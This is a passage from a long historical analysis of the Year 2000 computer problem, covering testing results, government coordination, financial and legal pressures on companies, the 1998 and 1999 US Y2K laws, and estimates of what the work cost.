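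Some equipment was never fully tested. The Defense Department told GAO that it could not test four of its critical communications systems under Year 2000 conditions because of safety, security or operational needs.

Even a successful test covered only the dates, data and connections the testers had tried. A program with a pivot year of 20 could pass every test for 2000 and still misread a date in 2020. Testing machines one at a time also could not show what would happen if several failed together. Gerald Poje of the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that companies had not reported any Y2K failure that could cause a catastrophic accident by itself. But he said the effect of several failures at once, such as a loss of power together with a fault in a plant's controls, was unclear. This gap was serious because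 the rollover would reach all the machines in a plant at the same moment.

### The falling estimates for embedded systems

Testing changed the forecast most for embedded systems. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, an analysis of test results had lowered the estimate to 0.001 percent, or one in 100,000, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Koskinen put the number of chips in the world at 30 to 50 billion. The earlier rate implied 600 million to 1.5 billion failures, and the later rate implied 300,000 to 500,000.

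The usual explanation is that most chips did not use the date. In an interview with the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), Koskinen said that when he started, not even the manufacturers knew how large the problem was. Investigation showed that the risk lay mainly in the control systems that collected information from the chips and ran the equipment. In his example of airport runway lights, the chips in the lights did not depend on the date, but the system that switched the lights on and off did.

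This also helps explain why Kraft's rate of 0.4 percent was hundreds of times higher than the final estimate for chips. Kraft was counting programmable controllers, which are more likely to use dates than a simple chip inside a light. Among only the controllers that used dates, the rate was 4 percent. An average for all chips was therefore a poor guide to the risk in a particular factory.

The higher figures from 1997 often measured something different as well. The British report that Thomas cites counted systems that failed compliance tests, and gave failure rates of 5 percent overall and about 15 percent for manufacturing. A device could fail such a test by printing the wrong year, even if it still did its job. The NRC found wrong dates in the logs and displays of radiation monitors and other safety equipment at nuclear plants, but these errors did not affect what the equipment did. More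 seriously, some plants had to repair the controls for feedwater and reactor coolant, which they needed to generate power. A single compliance rate would count a misdated log and a faulty feedwater control equally.

Electricity companies also found less trouble than they had feared. By February 1999 they had tested nearly 60 percent of their critical operating equipment and found it ready. Swanson, who represented the companies, told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that most of the problems were minor. He had a reason to be reassuring, but the later chip estimates supported his account.

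Where many organisations used the same equipment, one organisation's test could save the others work. Lifts were an early worry, and Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed. According to the Office of International Information Programs interview, about a year of testing showed that lifts did not have a problem, so organisations that started later could spend their time on other equipment. In mid-1999 the chemical industry's trade association and the US Environmental Protection Agency published a guide for chemical plants, listing the systems at risk and explaining how to fix them.

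## How did governments coordinate work that others had to do?

Millions of businesses, hospitals, towns and foreign governments owned the affected computers, and no authority could order all of them to act. Even with a guide to which systems to check, a chemical company had to do the checking itself, as did nearly every other owner outside the government. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded in its final report that regulation from the top had not been practical in the time available, except in industries that regulators already supervised closely. These included finance but not small chemical producers. Most information about readiness was also out of date by the time it was published. Governments therefore worked mostly by persuasion and by getting owners to tell each other what they had found.

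### Pressure from Congress and the auditors

The Social Security Administration, which pays American state pensions, started early because it had to calculate far into the future. In 1989 it found that its systems could not handle the move from 1999 to 2000. By 1995 it was so far ahead that its staff ran the government's first working group on the problem, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by John Koskinen* (1998).

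Most agencies had no such early shock, and much of the pressure on them came from Congress. In 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study of the problem and urged President Clinton to appoint an aide to direct the federal work, which Clinton did in 1998. In April 1996 a House subcommittee under Stephen Horn, a California Republican, held the first congressional hearing on Y2K. That July it issued the first of a series of report cards grading agencies on their progress. A bad grade had no legal effect, but the Energy Department later reported that the cards caught the attention of senior managers, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review of what the government had learned. Congress's own preparations also drew criticism. At a hearing in March 1998, Representative James Barcia complained that the House's information systems office had no plan for its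 repairs, Government Executive (1998) reported.

GAO added Y2K to its high-risk list in February 1997 to get agencies to pay more attention to it. The list covers government operations especially vulnerable to waste, fraud or mismanagement. Starting that May, OMB required the 24 major departments and agencies to report their progress every quarter. The first results showed that 21 percent of their mission-critical systems were compliant. In its second report, OMB sorted the agencies into tiers. Four had shown too little evidence of progress, 12 had shown some but still worried OMB, and eight appeared to be on course. By February 1998, OMB was listing seven agencies as making insufficient progress and had ordered them to move money from new projects to Y2K work, according to Nextgov's *Council chair to be 'facilitator'* (1998).

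These reports relied on what agencies said about themselves, and GAO told Congress in March 1998 that they had other gaps too. Agencies that were replacing a system did not have to report on the replacement unless it was at least two months late, even though the government had a poor record of delivering new systems on time. Independent agencies, including the SEC, had not been reporting at all until OMB asked 31 of them to do so that month.

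Even by the agencies' own figures, the work was going too slowly. In mid-February 1998, 35 percent of critical systems were compliant, only 14 percentage points more than nine months earlier. At that rate, about 70 percent would have been ready by January 1, 2000.

### What the President's Council could and could not do

Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion by executive order on 4 February 1998, and Koskinen, a former deputy director of OMB, became its chair the next month. Koskinen later said in the article *The Interview* that the consensus at the time was that the federal government would never finish.

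The White House's order, *Year 2000 Conversion* (1998), gave the chair some authority over federal agencies. He was to oversee their work and, jointly with the director of OMB, report on it to the president every quarter. Clinton told agency heads to give Y2K their highest priority, to supply the chair with information and staff on request, and to send the Council a representative who could commit the agency's resources. The chair had much less authority outside the federal government. He could coordinate federal policy towards the states and "promote appropriate Federal roles" towards private companies, but the order did not let him inspect companies, set them deadlines or fine them. It also created no rights enforceable in court, so a citizen could not use it to sue an agency that fell behind.

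Koskinen had a staff of two professionals and one assistant. He described his job as "coordinator, facilitator and catalyst", and he opposed paying for the federal repairs from a single Y2K account, so the money stayed with the agencies. GAO praised his appointment but wanted him to be firmer. In the spring of 1998 it argued that the Council had to use its influence to make agencies prevent disruptions, which Route Fifty's *GAO* (1998) summed up as a call to rein them in.

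One of Koskinen's first successes was to bring in the independent regulators, which usually keep their distance from White House initiatives. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020), he wrote that all of them agreed to join the Council, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Communications Commission. This mattered because the regulators had legal powers over banks and telephone companies that the Council lacked. Koskinen let each agency choose its own representative, as long as that person could make decisions on the spot, since there was no time to check back with headquarters.

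By July 1998 Koskinen had met the heads of 43 agencies and was attending the monthly management meetings of the six that OMB ranked lowest, including the Defense Department. He told reporters that he had no great new insights to offer. What he mainly did was press the agencies to postpone other computer work. The tax service, for example, got Congress to delay several parts of a reform law because they would have required too much new programming. The agency that ran Medicare also put off changes that Congress had ordered in a budget act. Both had to keep their programmers free for Y2K, and a White House official could help them to say no to everybody else. (The White House's own computers, Koskinen admitted at the same briefing, were not yet compliant.)

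Inside each agency, the decisive orders still had to come from its own leaders. In January 1998 GAO found that the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs air traffic control, had nobody in overall charge of Y2K, an incomplete inventory and no schedule. The agency then set up a Y2K office with authority over the work, and by September 1999 GAO judged its progress excellent. In August 1998 the Secretary of Defense told senior officials to treat Y2K as a major threat to military readiness, an order the Defense Department later called the turning point.

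Between February and November 1998, the share of compliant federal systems rose from 35 to 61 percent, nearly twice the gain of the previous nine months. GAO largely credited the Council and called its chair's leadership pivotal. Some of the increase would probably have come anyway, because a system counted as compliant only when the work on it was complete, so several years of repairs showed up towards the end. GAO was also praising an approach it had recommended, and it used the Council's record to argue for a permanent chief information officer for the whole government. OMB replied that Y2K had been a finite problem with a fixed deadline, much simpler than a continuing one such as computer security. OMB would have lost influence to a government-wide officer, but its objection is hard to dismiss, since agencies that put off other work for 18 months cannot do so indefinitely.

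### Working through trade associations

To reach private companies, the Council adopted a model that GAO had suggested in March 1998, based on the work of a presidential commission on protecting infrastructure. For each part of the economy, one federal agency worked with the associations that companies already belonged to. The Energy Department worked with the North American Electric Reliability Council on electricity and the American Petroleum Institute on oil, and the SEC worked with the Securities Industry Association. Eventually, more than 25 of these sector groups were in contact with over 250 organisations.

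The agency asked the association about the industry's readiness, the association surveyed its members, and the group passed the results to the Council. From January 1999 the Council published four quarterly assessments of the country's main sectors. One advantage for the Energy Department was that going through an association could address the electricity companies' worries about privacy and competition. Companies also feared lawsuits over anything they said about their products, and Congress passed a law in October 1998 to reduce that risk.

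Nobody had to answer the surveys. In January 1999 GAO complained that the Council still lacked information about railways, health care and local police. GAO said that if voluntary surveys failed, the Council might consider proposing a law that required disclosure. It also wanted the associations to name the companies that had replied, and the Council to record how many companies each survey had approached and how many had answered. Response rates matter because companies that are behind have the most reason not to reply. If an association surveys 1,000 companies and 90 of the 100 that reply are ready, it has learned very little about the other 900.

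The Council encouraged associations to publish the names. Some did, and Koskinen said that more companies took part as a result. By its fourth assessment the Council had data on railways, health care providers and emergency telephone services. It had more difficulty with small organisations. Government Executive's *Federal Y2K czar offers upbeat assessment* (1999) reported that in April 1999 the Council expected most large companies to be well prepared but remained concerned about health care, many smaller companies, local governments and even some states. A small firm is less likely to belong to a national association or to have anyone free to fill in its survey, so this method probably worked least well for the organisations most at risk.

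Industries also put pressure on each other. Telephone companies assessed the power companies, banks assessed the telephone companies, and the power companies assessed both, because a company could finish all its repairs and still fail if a supplier had not finished its own. A worried customer's report on a supplier's readiness was in some ways better evidence than the supplier's own survey answer, since the customer had no reason to flatter the supplier.

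The federal government also depended on the states, which ran ten of its most important programmes, including food stamps and unemployment insurance. At a meeting in Pennsylvania in October 1997, federal and state officials agreed to use four-digit years in the data they exchanged. Officials then listed every such exchange, with the people responsible at each end, and began testing the exchanges. Koskinen expected the tests to provide the first hard information about the states' readiness, because if an exchange worked, the systems behind it very likely worked too. The Council also held three summits with the states' Y2K coordinators and called them every month. Federal agencies could also help struggling states. The Agriculture Department's nutrition service, for example, paid a contractor to visit certain states and advise them on testing.

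The Senate committee, created in April 1998, had no power to pass laws and relied on publicity. It held 35 hearings and wrote hundreds of letters asking organisations what they had done. By its own account, the letters helped move responsibility in private companies from technical staff to top management. In February 1999 the committee told the Senate that it still could not predict what would happen on 1 January 2000, because the data did not exist (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 1999).

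### Britain's two campaigns

Britain also struggled to interest senior managers. Thomas quotes a parliamentary briefing on a May 1995 survey of 535 British organisations, which found that 70 percent of computer managers were fully aware of the problem but only 15 percent of senior managers were. Just 8 percent of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

In the summer of 1996 Britain's Conservative government began to act on the problem in both its own departments and private companies. The Deputy Prime Minister wrote to all departments to ask what state their systems were in, and a government computing agency coordinated their work. To raise awareness among companies, the trade ministry sponsored Taskforce 2000 jointly with the main employers' federation and the software industry's association. The Labour government that came to power in 1997 decided that Britain needed a better-funded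 body with full government backing, so it set up Action 2000, while Taskforce 2000 continued to operate. Action 2000's first budget was only £1 million, which the government later raised to £17 million.

The British government set aside £70 million in the 1998 budget to help small and medium-sized businesses develop the skills to assess and fix their systems. The American Council found businesses of this size the hardest to reach through associations. Britain also put Y2K on the formal agenda of the G8 summit of leading industrial countries, which it hosted in Birmingham that May.

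Other countries set up similar bodies. Canada's industry minister appointed a task force from business and government in September 1997, and it made 18 recommendations within about five months. The Netherlands had the Millennium Platform, and Belgium had Forum 2000.

### The United Nations meetings and the Cooperation Center

Koskinen thought that the greatest risks to the United States lay abroad, where he had no authority. He told reporters that if Singapore's stock exchange failed to open on the first Monday of 2000, Americans would have a problem they could not control. The Council therefore helped the United Nations bring together the officials in charge of Y2K in each country. About 120 countries sent delegates to the first meeting, in December 1998. Koskinen said later that probably half of the delegates "weren't sure why they were there". More than 170 countries came to the second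 meeting, in June 1999. According to the Senate committee, nearly all of them had by then begun a serious national effort.

The national coordinators at the first meeting wanted a permanent point of contact, so the International Y2K Cooperation Center opened in Washington in February 1999. The World Bank funded it directly, and several governments contributed help in kind. The World Bank also lent countries $169 million for Y2K work, and other aid to developing and emerging economies came to over $100 million. Private organisations spent far more on their own systems.

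The International Y2K Cooperation Center worked under United Nations auspices but was never officially part of the UN or the World Bank. Its final report (2000) presented this as an advantage, because the Center could approach governments with official blessing and still avoid the delays of a formal body. It could not order a country to do anything. It sent a bulletin to more than 400 correspondents about every ten days, ran a website of over 3,000 pages and organised 45 conferences in eight regions. Towards the end of 1999, the people involved adopted a rule of "pushing on any open door", which meant asking an institution for help once and moving on if it showed little interest.

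In finance, the national regulators had their own group, the Joint Year 2000 Council, which worked with Global 2000, an association of financial institutions. The Center credited this partnership with setting the tone for cooperation between governments and companies in other industries. Finance was also the easiest place to start, because regulators could already compel banks to act and the banks knew how quickly one institution's failure could spread to others.

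### How the Center explained the success

The Center drew 18 lessons from its work. It thought countries had cooperated because Y2K threatened all of them and because each depended on its neighbours. It also valued the free exchange of results, which spared late starters much of the testing and, in its view, helped them do about as well as early starters. But it noted that the early starters were the ones that depended most on technology. Some late starters may therefore have done well because they had less to repair, rather than because countries cooperated.

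Another lesson was to trust the people closest to the problem. Some outsiders worried that Russian gas supplies would fail, for instance, but Finland's gas company, which depended on them entirely, correctly said in public that they would not. The Center found that national coordinators almost always predicted the outcome in their own countries more accurately than outside organisations did. It argued that the coordinators had good reason to be careful, because the public would hold them responsible if they were too optimistic. It was less impressed by the confidential databases that many organisations had built. These were useful for checking particular products, such as medical devices, but for whole organisations, such as airports, they were usually no more accurate than public information.

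The Center was judging its own work. Its staff wrote the report, and its steering committee, which included Koskinen, approved the text. The coordinators praised in the report for their accuracy could review the final draft. Four outside reviewers also commented on several drafts, which is some protection against bias, and the Center said openly that it had only made the work easier for those who solved the Y2K problem.

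There is reason to be cautious about its praise for self-reporting. After the rollover, the Center asked countries to post their own incidents on its website, and 32 of them, including Britain, Canada and Germany, reported none. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem noted that reliable news services had described many incidents in those countries. The Center had forecast a quiet night and was also supplying the evidence that it had been quiet. Its records are therefore a poor guide to the number of smaller faults, although the main forecast holds up, since no government could have hidden a national power failure. The American figures had a similar weakness because the government could not require private companies to report every incident, as Willemssen (2000) told Congress on behalf of GAO in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*.

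## What made companies and suppliers act?

The President's Council had no way to punish a company that ignored Y2K. But the company's auditor, customers, bank and regulators could all penalize delay, and by 1998 most were doing so.

### Auditors, suppliers and certificates

Companies normally prepare their accounts on the assumption that they will stay in business. An auditor had reason to doubt that assumption if a company's billing or production systems might fail in January 2000. According to Thomas, most audit firms had written to their clients about this by 1997. The firms would need certificates that all business-critical systems and equipment would keep working before they could approve the accounts on the usual basis. A company that did nothing risked having its auditor's doubts appear in its published accounts, where lenders and investors would read them. Directors who had ignored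 their own computer staff probably found this risk harder to dismiss.

Few companies could certify equipment that someone else had built, so they asked their suppliers, who had to ask their own. FindLaw's *The Year 2000 Crisis*, a lawyers' guide, warned businesses to expect letters from vendors and customers that might request certificates, warranties or indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses). A supplier that didn't answer could lose the customer. Some suppliers wrote first. In June 1998 the builder Bovis warned the owners of 870 buildings it had put up since 1984 that the heating, ventilation and burglar alarms might fail.

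The demand for certificates also gave suppliers a chance to make money. Thomas says many forced their customers into unnecessary upgrades, and some refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock. Such equipment kept no date of its own, but customers still needed a certificate for the auditor, and buying a new model could be the only way to get one. Thomas names no companies and gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how common these practices were.

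Charging for a real repair was less clearly an abuse. NCR, which made cash machines, sold its software fix for about $500 to $1,000 a machine, according to ATM Marketplace, and could not upgrade machines built before 1985. The maker of the home accounting program Quicken gave a free fix to buyers of the 1998 version but not to owners of older versions. SCL's *Y2K*, an article from a British society for computer law, objected to the common practice of treating compliance as an optional extra. It argued that suppliers who thought they had no liability for non-compliant systems were wrong in law.

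### Visa's fines

Fixing credit card systems took a different kind of pressure, because the company with the faulty equipment was often not the one that suffered. A shop's terminal that misread the expiry year 00 would reject a valid card from any bank. The customer would be annoyed with the bank, which could do nothing about the terminal.

Visa at first avoided the problem by banning its members from issuing cards that expired after December 1999. The ban had lasted five years when The Independent reported that it was about to end. American Express was also not yet issuing cards with later expiry dates, because not all of its 1.5 million European merchants were ready. If it waited until January 1999, its new cards would last less than a year instead of the usual three.

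Visa then threatened to fine any of its 20,000 member banks, and any merchant or card payment processor, more than $160,000 a month if its card systems were not compliant. At that rate, a year's delay would cost almost $2 million, which was a good reason to repair equipment even if its failures mainly hurt other banks.

### Bank supervisors

American bank supervisors could order banks to act, but at first they preferred guidelines and inspections. American Banker reported their first enforcement action over the Year 2000 problem, in late 1997, against Putnam-Greene Financial, a small banking group in Georgia. The Federal Reserve ordered the group to repair its systems on a strict timetable and report its progress often. A lawyer at the banks' trade association thought the case might be extreme, since the group had a history of technical problems.

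*Year 2000 Bank Examinations The Regulators Have Arrived*, from the law firm newsletter Financial Services Regulatory Report, describes what such an order could involve. In December 1998 the Federal Reserve told Zia New Mexico Bank to appoint a senior manager for Y2K acceptable to the regulator. The bank's board had to meet at least every two weeks to review the work and send in the minutes. The bank also had to file monthly reports and get its repair and test plans approved before using them. According to the newsletter, banks that stayed behind could face fines and, ultimately, a forced sale.

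Bank supervisors rated banks on their preparations and could penalize those that fell behind, before any system failed. Under FDIC's *Year 2000 Readiness Assessments* (1999), a letter from the agency that insures bank deposits, a bank could get the lowest rating if it finished its critical tests more than 30 days after the 30 June 1999 deadline. A poor rating could lead to a legal order, a fine, higher insurance premiums, or refusal of the bank's applications to the agency. By the end of March, the FDIC had rated 5,709 of its 5,867 banks satisfactory and 14 unsatisfactory. In December, OTS's *Federal and State Regulators Remain Confident That Banks and Thrifts Are Y2K* (1999), a statement from the savings bank regulator, put all 10,200 American banks and thrifts in the top category. These ratings measured preparation, but they were stronger evidence than a trade association's survey because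 inspectors had visited the banks.

Bank regulators also put pressure on companies they did not supervise, through the banks that lent to them. *Guidance Concerning the Year 2000 Impact on Customers*, from the FFIEC, the council through which the federal bank regulators coordinate, told banks to have largely finished assessing their important customers by 30 September 1998. It suggested that banks write Y2K promises into loan agreements, with a right to demand early repayment if the borrower broke them. A manufacturer with such an agreement could therefore have to repay its loan early because of unfinished Y2K repairs, even if it had never missed a payment.

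Regulators also dealt directly with some of the banks' suppliers. In August 1999 they made an agreement with Global Payment Systems about the readiness of its card services. They ended it on 1 December because the company had met its terms, according to the OCC's *Year 2000 Agreement with Global Payment Systems Lifted by Regulators* (1999).

### Brokers and the stock market

The SEC put similar pressure on brokers. It required them to report on their readiness by 31 August 1998, and SEC (1998) announced fines of $25,000 for firms that had filed neither of two required parts. InvestmentNews' *Fed Computer Rules May Punch Little Guys* counted 96 fined firms, most of them tiny. One was Allegheny, whose owner said he had asked the SEC for help with the questions and got none. His $5,000 fine was about a quarter of his annual income. The fines made firms report but fell largely on businesses whose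 failure would have done little harm to the market.

The penalty later became much heavier, and brokers that had not certified their systems by 15 November 1999 faced legal action that could have closed them before the new year. Financial Planning's *Brokers, Transfer Agents Said to be Y2K Ready* reported that all 8,300 had certified their systems, 23 of them only after the end of August.

For most other public companies, the SEC's main tool was disclosure. These companies must tell investors about anything material, meaning important enough to affect a decision to invest. SEC staff issued guidance on Y2K in October 1997. The next month, Senator Robert Bennett introduced a bill to make the SEC demand more information about the problem. The staff revised their guidance in January 1998.

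The company reports of March 1998 were disappointing. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that some companies left Y2K out on the grounds that it was not a material threat. According to ESJ's *Countdown to Year 2000* (1998), 30 percent of public reports did not mention it. Many corporations suggested privately to Senate staff that they would rather pay an SEC fine than see their share price drop. A 1 percent fall would take $10 million off the value of a $1 billion company, far more than the fines the SEC was imposing on brokers.

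The SEC replaced the staff guidance with a formal release that took effect on 4 August 1998. In the Federal Register (1998), it said that far more companies were disclosing Y2K issues but that many still weren't giving investors the quality of information they expected. Its chairman, Arthur Levitt, also wrote to executives at more than 9,000 companies. According to FindLaw's *SEC Issues Formal Guidance on Year 2000 Disclosures*, the SEC expected Y2K to be material for "the vast majority" of companies, and expected companies to take reasonable steps to check any outside business whose failure could seriously affect them. This gave companies another reason to write to their suppliers.

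### Why companies were afraid to answer

A supplier that received such a letter had good reason to say as little as possible. If it said its product was compliant and the product failed, the customer could sue over a false statement. If it admitted a fault, the customer could use the admission as evidence. Competitors who wanted to share test results also had to worry about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between them.

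Kaner (1998), in *Y2K, How Can I Sue Thee?*, reported that some lawyers expected almost no Y2K lawsuits, because customers would find it nearly impossible to sue software vendors, while others predicted a great many. The first case had already given suppliers reason to worry. Mulvin (2020), in *Distributing liability*, a history of the American legal battles over Y2K, describes how the Michigan supermarket Produce Palace sued the maker of its cash registers, TEC America, in July 1997, complaining that cards expiring after 1999 made the registers crash, sometimes for five hours. TEC said that it had no contract with the shop, and another company had installed the system, but TEC still paid $240,000 of the $250,000 settlement. By September 1998 there were at least 16 Y2K suits. The research firm Gartner predicted damages claims of up to $1 trillion, although its own research director admitted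 that nobody knew.

### The 1998 law on sharing information

The U.S. *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* became law on 19 October 1998. It covered almost anything one party told another about Y2K readiness, plans or tests. Anyone who sued over a false statement now had to prove that it was material and that the speaker had known it was false, intended to deceive or been reckless about its accuracy. An honest mistake therefore did not make the speaker liable. The proof had to be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than in most civil cases.

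Written statements labelled as Year 2000 readiness disclosures had further protection. If a pump maker published a labelled notice that one of its controllers would fail on 1 January, a customer who sued generally could not use the notice to prove that the controller was faulty. A court could lift this protection in cases of bad faith or fraud. A company that passed on a supplier's statement could protect itself by including a note that it had not checked the contents, unless the company knew they were false or intended to mislead.

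Under the Act, a statement did not normally change an existing contract or warranty. Suppliers could answer letters without taking on new obligations, but their answers were less useful to customers who had hoped for a guarantee. The Act did not restrict regulators' own lawsuits. It also did not protect advertising claims to consumers, or companies' SEC filings when investors sued under securities law.

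The Act exempted companies from antitrust law when they cooperated solely to prevent Y2K failures or share information about them. The exemption lasted until July 2001 and did not cover price fixing, boycotts or dividing up markets. Federal agencies could also make special requests for information. They had to keep the answers secret unless the company agreed to release them, and nobody could use the answers in a civil lawsuit. This made it safer for companies to reply but kept the replies from the public.

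But none of this obliged anyone to answer. Three months after the Act passed, GAO still complained that the Council knew little about railways and health care.

### The 1999 law on lawsuits

The U.S. *Y2K Act* (Public Law 106-37), which President Clinton signed on 20 July 1999, went further by limiting lawsuits over the failures themselves. It applied to suits brought after 1 January 1999 over failures that occurred before 2003, but not to claims for death or personal injury.

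Before suing for damages, a customer had to describe the fault and the loss in writing and say what remedy it wanted. The supplier then had 30 days to reply. If it proposed a repair or offered to settle out of court, it got another 60 days to do so. A supplier that failed to answer, or did not say what it would do, could be sued after the first 30 days, although people often described the rule as a 90-day grace period.

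The Act also changed how defendants shared damages in non-contract cases. Under the older rule of joint and several liability, an injured party could collect all the damages from any one defendant. Suppose a faulty controller floods a warehouse and ruins $100,000 of stock, and a jury puts 70 percent of the blame on the manufacturer and 30 percent on the installer. If the manufacturer is bankrupt, the installer would owe the full $100,000 under the older rule. Under the Act, it would owe $30,000 plus, in the ordinary case, 30 percent of the missing $70,000, or $51,000 in total, and the warehouse owner would lose the other $49,000. The older rule still applied to defendants who knowingly committed fraud or intended the injury. The Act also gave consumers and people with little money more help in recovering a bankrupt defendant's share.

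Small defendants also got a cap on punitive damages, which courts award to punish rather than to compensate. For businesses with fewer than 50 full-time employees, the cap was $250,000 or three times the compensation awarded, whichever was lower, unless they had meant to cause the injury. Larger companies had no cap, but anyone suing them had to meet the higher standard of proof.

Two less prominent rules probably mattered more to customers. Courts had to enforce written contracts strictly, including clauses disclaiming the vendor's responsibility, with limited exceptions under state law. A customer suing outside a contract generally could not recover lost sales or the cost of a halted business unless the failure had also damaged other property.

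The Act did give vendors one clear reason to share information. Customers could not recover losses they could reasonably have avoided by using available information, including repair advice from the vendor. A vendor could therefore reduce what it might later owe by publishing a fix.

### Did the laws move costs from vendors to customers?

The US Chamber of Commerce and about 90 industry representatives drafted the demands behind the 1999 Act. A Chamber spokesman said they wanted to end the "legal lottery" that rewarded plaintiffs' lawyers. Trial lawyers, consumer groups and, at first, the White House opposed the bill. The president of the trial lawyers' association argued that it would weaken the incentive to make repairs. Both sides had money at stake, and both parties in Congress wanted the technology industry's support. Clinton threatened a veto but signed the bill after winning only minor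 changes.

Mulvin concludes that the Act protected larger and richer companies that played only a marginal part in a failure, and made claims harder to prove. The Act's text supports much of this. In the warehouse example, the Act shifts $49,000 of the loss from the installer to the owner. A shop in Produce Palace's position would also have struggled to recover lost sales from a manufacturer it had no contract with.

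But customers were already paying for much of the problem before Congress acted. FindLaw's *Countdown to 2000* noted that software usually came with disclaimers and that courts had generally upheld vendors' refusal to pay for lost business. SCL's *Battling over the Bug* describes a suit by owners of older Quicken versions who would have to buy an upgrade. The court dismissed all their claims because the software had not yet failed and they had not yet paid for the upgrade. So the Act, in some cases, worsened a disadvantage that customers already had.

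The trial lawyers' fear about repairs is difficult to test because Clinton signed the Act less than six months before the rollover, when most large organisations had already decided what to repair. Even without the Act, a customer with a faulty system would have had to buy the upgrade before a court could decide who should pay for it.

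## What did the work cost, and what did the money buy?

Estimates of global spending on Y2K range from about $200 billion to more than $800 billion. Few organisations kept separate accounts for the work, and those that did disagreed about what to include. A company that bought new computers in 1999, for example, could count the whole purchase as a Y2K cost, or none of it.

The most careful work on the total US cost came from the Commerce Department and the market research company International Data Corporation (IDC). *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), written for the department, compared the available figures six weeks before the rollover. IDC surveyed organisations about their spending and revised its estimates several times.

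| Who made the estimate | Date | What it covers | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB and Koskinen | December 1999 and January 2000 | US federal government | $8.4–8.5 billion | Agencies' reports, part records and part estimates |
| Brown and Campbell | November 1999 | United States, 1995–2001 | About $100 billion | Company filings and IDC's surveys |
| IDC | October 1999 | United States, 1995–2001, computing costs only | $114 billion | Surveys of about 2,200 organisations |
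| IDC | Early 2000 | United States | $134 billion | Interviews with companies in 17 countries |
| IDC | Early 2000 | World | $320 billion | The same interviews |
| Koskinen | January 2000 | World | About $200 billion | The American figure, doubled |
| Early forecasters | Before most of the work | World | $300–600 billion | Largely guesswork, in Koskinen's view |

### The federal figure

The federal total is the closest figure to an actual count, because agencies had to report their costs to OMB every quarter. OMB expected a final bill of $8.4 billion for 1996 to 2000, according to Government Executive, and Koskinen put it at $8.5 billion on New Year's Day, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (2000). The agencies' first estimate, in February 1997, was $2.3 billion. INPUT's *Y2000 Preparedness and Its Impact on the Federal Government* (1997), an outside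 forecast from the same year, was much closer at $10.9 billion.

In 1999 GAO asked the 24 main agencies how they had calculated their Y2K costs for 1996 to 1998. Seven had recorded what they spent. Five had recorded some costs and estimated others, such as staff time. Nine had not tracked Y2K spending separately, and three did not explain their method. The Interior Department pointed out that nobody had required it to keep such records.

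Some of the money went to work unrelated to Y2K, as the office of Dick Armey, the House majority leader, said. An OMB spokeswoman called this claim "pure fiction", Route Fifty reported, but GAO found several agencies using emergency Y2K money to make up for cuts in their ordinary budgets, which had included other work. OMB itself had left some Transportation and Treasury spending out of its totals for this reason. The sums OMB identified came to less than $200 million, so they hardly change the total.

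### The American total

Staff at the Federal Reserve added up what companies had disclosed in their filings to the SEC. They put private spending for 1998 to 2000 at $50 billion, and added $10 billion for the federal government and $5 billion for states and local authorities, which makes $65 billion. (The last of these looks reasonable beside Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Spending More Than $3 Billion on Y2K Problem* (1999), which counted $3.3 billion in 43 states.)

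IDC's $114 billion is much higher because it covers seven years. Its figures for 1998, 1999 and 2000 were $31.9 billion, $28.9 billion and $5.2 billion, or $66 billion together, so two different methods gave almost the same total for those three years. The agreement is partly luck, since IDC left out legal fees and chips in non-computing equipment, and the Federal Reserve staff thought their own figure for companies was probably low. The other $48 billion, nearly all of it for 1995 to 1997, rests on IDC's surveys alone. Brown and Campbell settled on about $100 billion, or $365 for each American. They were confident that the cost was at least $50 billion and thought it unlikely to exceed $150 billion.

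IDC said one of its worldwide totals, from a survey of 12,000 businesses, was accurate to within 5 percent, according to Tech Monitor. Yet its estimate for the United States rose 18 percent between October 1999 and early 2000, to the $134 billion that the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem quoted. Some of that rise may come from counting more kinds of cost. Even a survey that records companies' answers accurately can also depend on what each company chose to count as Y2K spending. In 2006 IDC repeated the $134 billion figure, added $13 billion for fixing faults in 2000 and 2001, and put worldwide spending before the rollover at $308 billion, Fox Business reported.

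### The worldwide total

Koskinen told the Office of International Information Programs that he reached $200 billion by assuming that the Commerce Department's $100 billion for the United States was close to half of world spending. He had little to base that share on. The Senate committee thought the United States had a quarter of the world's computer assets, while GAO put its share of computer capacity at nearly half. If spending had followed the lower figure, the world total would have been $400 billion. IDC's totals imply an American share of about 42 percent, which would make the world total roughly $240 billion.

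The International Y2K Cooperation Center also estimated the cost at $200 billion, but it attributed all of that spending to private organisations, while Koskinen's total included governments. Koskinen sat on the Center's steering committee, so its figure is probably a repeat of his rather than an independent estimate.

Koskinen dismissed the early forecasts of $300 billion to $600 billion as "pretty much guesses", and thought the width of the range showed this. The forecasters had to predict what the work would need, while the Commerce Department could look at what organisations reported spending. In January 2000 people were still quoting totals of $300 billion to $500 billion, which Koskinen said did not correspond to reality, although he admitted that his own estimate was the lowest anyone would hear. His argument is stronger against $600 billion than against $300 billion, because IDC had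 also asked organisations about their spending and arrived at a total of $320 billion. Thomas gives a range of $300 billion to $500 billion but says the evidence for that range is weak.

The highest totals are hard to believe. PMI, the project managers' professional association, described an index that put the cost at $858 billion in November 1998, up from $719 billion in April. According to the index, $238 billion was spent in the previous six months. But IDC expected spending of $87 billion for all of 1998, according to Enterprise Systems Journal's *Sooner or Later, It Adds up to Real Money* (1998).

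### The price of a line of code

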